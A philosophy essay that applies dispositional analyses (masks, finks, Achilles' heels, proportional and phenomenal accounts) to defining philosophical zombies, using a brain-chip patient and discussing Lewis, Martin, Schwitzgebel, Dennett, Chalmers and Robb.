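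Damage to a speech region can mask the disposition to report a smell in the same way. The patient smells the coffee, knows what it is and tries to say so, but cannot. The disposition to smell coffee is not masked, since the patient is smelling it. To mask that disposition, something would have to stop the patient from smelling the coffee, as a local anaesthetic stops a dental patient from feeling the drill.

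C. B. Martin (1994) found a different problem. He imagined a live electrical wire attached to a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it dead. The wire is live whenever nobody is touching it, but nobody who touches it gets a shock. Philosophers call such a device a fink. Unlike a mask, which leaves a disposition in place but blocks its usual effect, a fink removes the disposition just when someone tests it.

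A brain chip could do the same by accident. Suppose that a chip supports the experience of smell but has a badly designed safety circuit. Asking the patient about a smell causes a burst of activity in nearby tissue, which the circuit misclassifies as a seizure, and it shuts the chip down for a minute. The patient honestly answers "Nothing" every time, yet enjoys the smell of coffee every morning when nobody asks. The surgeons would learn more by waiting for the patient to mention a smell unprompted.

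Martin's device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live whenever a conductor approaches. A chip that worked this way would support experience only when someone asked a question. The patient would then smell the coffee and correctly say so. They would pass every test but smell nothing for the rest of the day. An examiner who concluded that the patient always smelled things would be making the same mistake as someone who thinks a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door.

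### Repairing the analysis

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis accepted that Martin had refuted the simple analysis and proposed a more complicated one. Roughly, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if it has some internal property B such that, if C occurred and the object kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause it to do M. Martin's wire keeps its disposition because its free electrons would conduct electricity if the device did not interfere. Similarly, the patient with the faulty safety circuit is disposed to smell coffee when asked, because the chip would support the smell if it stayed on.

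Lewis's analysis handles masks less easily. The wrapped glass keeps its brittle structure when someone hits it and still does not break. Lewis suggested describing the disposition more specifically. The glass may not be disposed to break when someone hits it, but it is disposed to break when hit without the packing. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen use a similar idea to defend the simple analysis against finks as well as masks.

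If they are right, the patient with speech damage is not disposed to report smells when asked, but is disposed to report them when asked while having a working speech region. Who counts as a zombie then depends heavily on how the reporting definition is worded. Without any qualification, the definition counts anyone whose reports are blocked as a zombie. If it says that a conscious person would report their experience "unless something interferes", it may become empty. Anyone's silence could be the result of interference, so the definition would be consistent with any failure to report.

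The chip raises a further difficulty because it is now part of the patient's brain, whereas Martin's device is separate from the wire. Choi imagines an object with the same microstructure as a fragile glass and an additional internal property that would destroy this structure as soon as anyone struck it. He denies that the object is fragile. *Unfinkable dispositions* likewise argues that finks inside an object cannot affect its dispositions in the way external ones can. Several other philosophers disagree.

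If Choi is right, the patient does lack the disposition to smell coffee when someone asks about it. But they are still disposed to smell coffee when nobody asks, which is enough to show that they have not lost their sense of smell. Neither side of this dispute therefore has to treat the patient as a zombie, even with respect to smell, because the test covers only one narrow disposition among many.

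### Repeated failures

Manley and Wasserman (*On linking dispositions and conditionals*, 2008) think that even an analysis of dispositions that copes with finks and masks will fail for other reasons. One is the problem of Achilles' heels. A sturdy concrete block might have a weak point and shatter if it fell on one corner at exactly the wrong angle. If it is hanging from a crane at that angle, it would break if someone dropped it, but it is not fragile. Similarly, a patient might be good at reporting smells and fail only when tired, with a cold, and facing an examiner who mumbles.

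On their own proposal, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases in which C occurs. Each case is a completely specific situation, such as a fall from a certain height onto a certain surface at a certain angle. Context helps determine which proportion is suitable. The concrete block would survive nearly all of its possible falls, and a wine glass would survive few. The proposal also explains how one object can be more fragile than another, which a single yes-or-no conditional cannot do.

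Suppose there are 1,000 equally important ways in which an examiner could offer a patient coffee and ask about the smell, and the patient would report the smell in 850 of them. That is probably enough for a disposition to report it. If the patient fails once, the examiner learns only that the patient would not report it in all 1,000, and the patient might still report it in the other 999.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence if the examiner chooses the cases at random. A patient who would report the smell in half of them has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing ten times in a row, so after ten failures the examiner can reasonably conclude that the proportion is low. But real examiners often use the same cup and nearly the same question on a single afternoon, when the patient may have a cold. To estimate the proportion, they have to vary the smells, the questions and the days.

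Even a perfect estimate would measure only the disposition to report. The patient with the faulty safety circuit would fail in nearly every case where someone asks, so on this account they have no disposition to report smells when asked. Ten or a hundred failures would correctly show this, but they would not show that the patient lacks the disposition to smell coffee, because a chip patient may have a lasting reporting defect, like some of the people in the earlier calculation.

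The proportional account has problems too. Counting cases does not give a proportion, because a glass could fall at infinitely many angles, and mathematically there are as many between 0 and 10 degrees as between 0 and 90. Someone has to decide how much weight each range of cases gets. The same is true of the ways someone might ask about coffee, so a figure such as 850 out of 1,000 is only an illustration. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, also argues that Manley and Wasserman's cases have to be even more specific than their paper implies.

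It is also awkward to let context decide what proportion is enough. A nurse might call a patient responsive if they answer three questions out of ten, while an examiner studying memory might require nine. This variation is harmless for the word "responsive", but if "zombie" worked the same way, two people who agreed on every fact about a patient could disagree about whether the patient was a zombie because they had different purposes.

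In later work, Vetter gives up the idea that every disposition needs a triggering condition. On her view, a thing is fragile if it can break and does so in enough of the relevant cases, whatever the cause. This suits the experiential definition quite well, because experience has no single trigger comparable to dropping a glass. People can have experiences with their eyes closed, in a silent room, and while dreaming. A zombie would be someone who cannot have experiences, or would have them in almost no relevant case.

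### Dispositions to have experiences

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) relies on dispositions to have experiences to explain what it is to believe something. Such dispositions may seem odd, since the usual examples of dispositions are things like dissolving and breaking. Suppose Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. He will say so if asked, go to the fridge when he wants a beer, and conclude that there is beer in the house. He will also feel surprised if he opens the door and finds none. Schwitzgebel calls this last tendency a phenomenal disposition, because it is a tendency to have an experience and not just to look startled.

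On this account, a person believes something if they match the typical pattern of such dispositions closely enough, and no single disposition is essential. Joe might believe he has beer but not offer any to a thirsty guest because he is stingy, because speaking would set off a bomb, or because he has just blacked out. Schwitzgebel says that we "excuse" such failures, so they don't count against Joe's belief. But if Joe sincerely denies having beer and nothing else explains the denial, he probably doesn't believe there is any. Schwitzgebel offers no general rule for telling these cases apart, but he suggests that an excused failure usually occurs in a narrow range of circumstances, while a real lack of belief tends to show up in many other ways.

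This approach can also be applied to the experiential definition. A person who is not a zombie is disposed to feel pain when pinched, to see colours when they open their eyes, and so on. Failing to feel the pinch under anaesthesia, or to see colours while asleep, doesn't count against having these dispositions. No particular experience is essential, and someone is a zombie only if they lack nearly all of these dispositions.

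The experiential definition is clear about sleepers and perfect mimics, but it will have borderline cases, as belief does. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana but becomes suspicious when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes. He thinks that once we have described all her tendencies, there is no further fact about whether she "really" believes her denial. A patient in a deep coma may be a similar borderline case, because the patient would have experiences if a future surgeon rebuilt the damaged part of the brain. If we count such a repair among the suitable conditions, hardly anyone is a zombie, since a good enough surgeon might restore almost any brain. But we can't exclude all outside help, because some sleepers need an alarm clock to wake up.

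Schwitzgebel's account also helps with people who feel much more than they show. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves to hide nearly every sign of it, and Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", who have beliefs and wishes about the weather but cannot act on them. Earlier dispositional theories dealt mostly with behaviour, so they had difficulty accounting for such beings. Schwitzgebel can say that they have the right phenomenal dispositions and an excuse for their lack of behaviour. By the same reasoning, they are not zombies on the experiential definition.

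A perfect mimic is the reverse of a weather watcher. It behaves as if there were beer in the fridge and draws the right conclusions, but it never feels surprise. On Schwitzgebel's account, it seems to match only part of the pattern for the belief, so saying that it believes there is beer may be neither quite right nor wrong. The same would apply to saying that it believes it is conscious.

Schwitzgebel takes experience for granted and uses it to explain belief, an approach he still defends in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*. The experiential definition of a zombie also presupposes experience. It specifies who counts as a zombie, but not what experience is or how an examiner could detect it.

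### What a strict zombie lacks

So far, dispositions have mostly helped to explain why someone with experience might fail a test, but they are much less helpful for philosophical zombies in the strict sense. Such a zombie has all the behavioural dispositions of its conscious twin, and any mask or fink that affected one would affect the other in the same way.

Strict zombies are impossible under the reporting definition, at least if the brain makes judgments regardless of experience. The definition requires a zombie to lack the disposition to judge and report that it is conscious, but a physical duplicate of a person must have this disposition. This does not show that every physical duplicate of a person has experience, because a duplicate without experience would simply not count as a zombie under this definition.

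The experiential definition allows for strict zombies, but they are undetectable. Ordinarily, some test can detect a missing disposition. A dead wire and a live one may look alike, but only the live one lights a bulb. The strict zombie lacks the disposition to feel pain when pinched, yet every visible effect of the pinch is the same as in someone who feels pain.

Robb points out that a power doesn't have to be a power to affect physical things, so something with no visible effects can still be a disposition. The disposition to feel pain shows itself in the pain, which the person feeling it is aware of even if nobody else can tell.

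### Is there anything left to be missing?

Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, thinks people believe in this hidden difference only because they do not take the definition of a zombie seriously and imagine something simpler than a person. A luna moth, his example of a simple creature, may fly towards a mate's scent without feeling lust, but a zombie that behaves like a human must be far more complicated. If an examiner asked it what answering the previous question was like, it would have to reply sensibly, so it needs states that work like beliefs about its own states. Dennett calls such a zombie a "zimbo".

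Dennett then considers pain. In a simple animal, a damage sensor may connect almost directly to a movement, but in a human, other goals can override the damage signal, as when someone carries a hot dish to the table before putting it down. This conflict has later effects. The person remembers how awful it was, complains, plans to use oven gloves next time, and perhaps wonders why pain has to hurt so much. He holds that describing all of these "powers and dispositional effects" is describing the conscious feeling. A zimbo has all of them, including the tendency to wonder why pain hurts.

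If that is right, Dennett argues, people who believe in zombies have two options. They can admit that zimboes are conscious and therefore not zombies, or they can insist that zimboes lack a further ingredient that makes no difference to what a person thinks, remembers or wants. He compares this ingredient to health. It would be silly, he thinks, to imagine someone whose organs all work perfectly and who can climb Everest, but who has no health. We could not remove health while leaving the body's functions intact, and he thinks the same is true of consciousness. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he had already written that qualia just are complexes of dispositions.

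Dennett (2015) argues in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?* that neurons combine, compare and pass on signals, but never turn them into some further medium before they reach muscles and glands. A zombie might lack such a medium if one existed, but since none does, he sees nothing for a zombie to lack.

Dennett also wrote in 1991 that zombies are actual and that "We're all zombies." Newman quotes this in *Dennett's Consciousness Explained*, along with Dennett's footnote warning that quoting it out of context would be desperately dishonest. The remark is part of Dennett's argument about zimboes. He accepts that people feel pain, and means that they have everything zimboes have and that there is no further ingredient for people to have or lack.

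People who think experience is more than a set of dispositions can accept nearly everything Dennett says about zimboes. A handout from the Oxford Philosophical Society quotes Chalmers's description of his own zombie twin, which is awake, directs its attention and can report its internal states. Chalmers therefore grants the twin the abilities Dennett insists on, but he thinks it could have all of them and still feel nothing.

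They can also reject the comparison with health. Once we know that all of someone's organs work as they should, we know that the person is healthy. With pain, a question seems to remain, because someone could know every complaint and memory that an injury is disposed to cause and still wonder whether it hurts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on zombies, Chalmers argues that his opponents need to explain how physical facts could entail experience, and he expects every attempt to fail. Dennett would reply that the remaining question is an illusion and that zimboes would share it.

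The comparison with health shows that Dennett's view is coherent, but it will mainly persuade those who already suspect that experience is a matter of what the brain does. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about functionalism, the view that mental states consist in their causal roles. If functionalism is true, zombies are impossible, but one cannot simply assume it in an argument about zombies. Nor can Chalmers's side simply assume that there is something more to pain. Dennett has a stronger case when he corrects how people imagine zombies. For example, Flanagan and Polger thought zombies would be very unlikely to develop words for experience. Dennett answers that if zombies behave exactly as we do, they must be exactly as likely as we are to develop such words.

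Lloyd accepts less than Dennett does. He grants, for the sake of argument, that there is a real difference between zombies and people, but holds that it would not affect anyone's conclusions, even about ethics. That would not reassure someone about to have chips put in their brain, because they want to know whether they will feel anything afterwards, not just what others will conclude.

### Powers that are also qualities

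Robb offers another reason to think that a being with all of a person's dispositions is missing nothing, and it does not require feelings to be only dispositions. In the theory of properties he developed with John Heil, every property is both a quality and a power, and the quality and the power are the same property considered in two ways. So nothing could have exactly the same powers as a pain without having the same felt quality.

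Suppose Robb has a twin who shares all of his dispositions, down to how his particles shift slightly under the gravity of a passing car. For every property of Robb's, including those that make him conscious, the twin must have one with exactly the same powers. Properties with exactly the same powers have exactly the same qualities, so the twin has the same experiences as Robb. An exact dispositional zombie is therefore impossible.

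*Powerful Qualities, Zombies and Inconceivability* uses the same theory of properties against Chalmers's argument and concludes that strict zombies are not even conceivable. Robb is more cautious. To rule out strict zombies, he also has to assume that the qualities of a person's experience are among those that underlie their physical dispositions. He concedes that this would be false if minds were separate from bodies, as Descartes believed. Both arguments also depend on the claim that a quality and a power can be the same thing, which some critics find hard even to understand.

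Robb's argument does not apply to a being that shares only some of a person's dispositions. Two substances may both dissolve in water although people can digest only one, so sharing one power does not mean sharing every quality. A chip may send the same signals as the neurons it replaced, but it does not use oxygen as they did, and alcohol does not affect it in the same way. Robb's theory does not rule out that the chip's other qualities also differ and that the patient feels nothing. Dennett would dismiss this worry if the patient still remembered, complained and made plans as before, but on Robb's view such a patient could still be a functional zombie.
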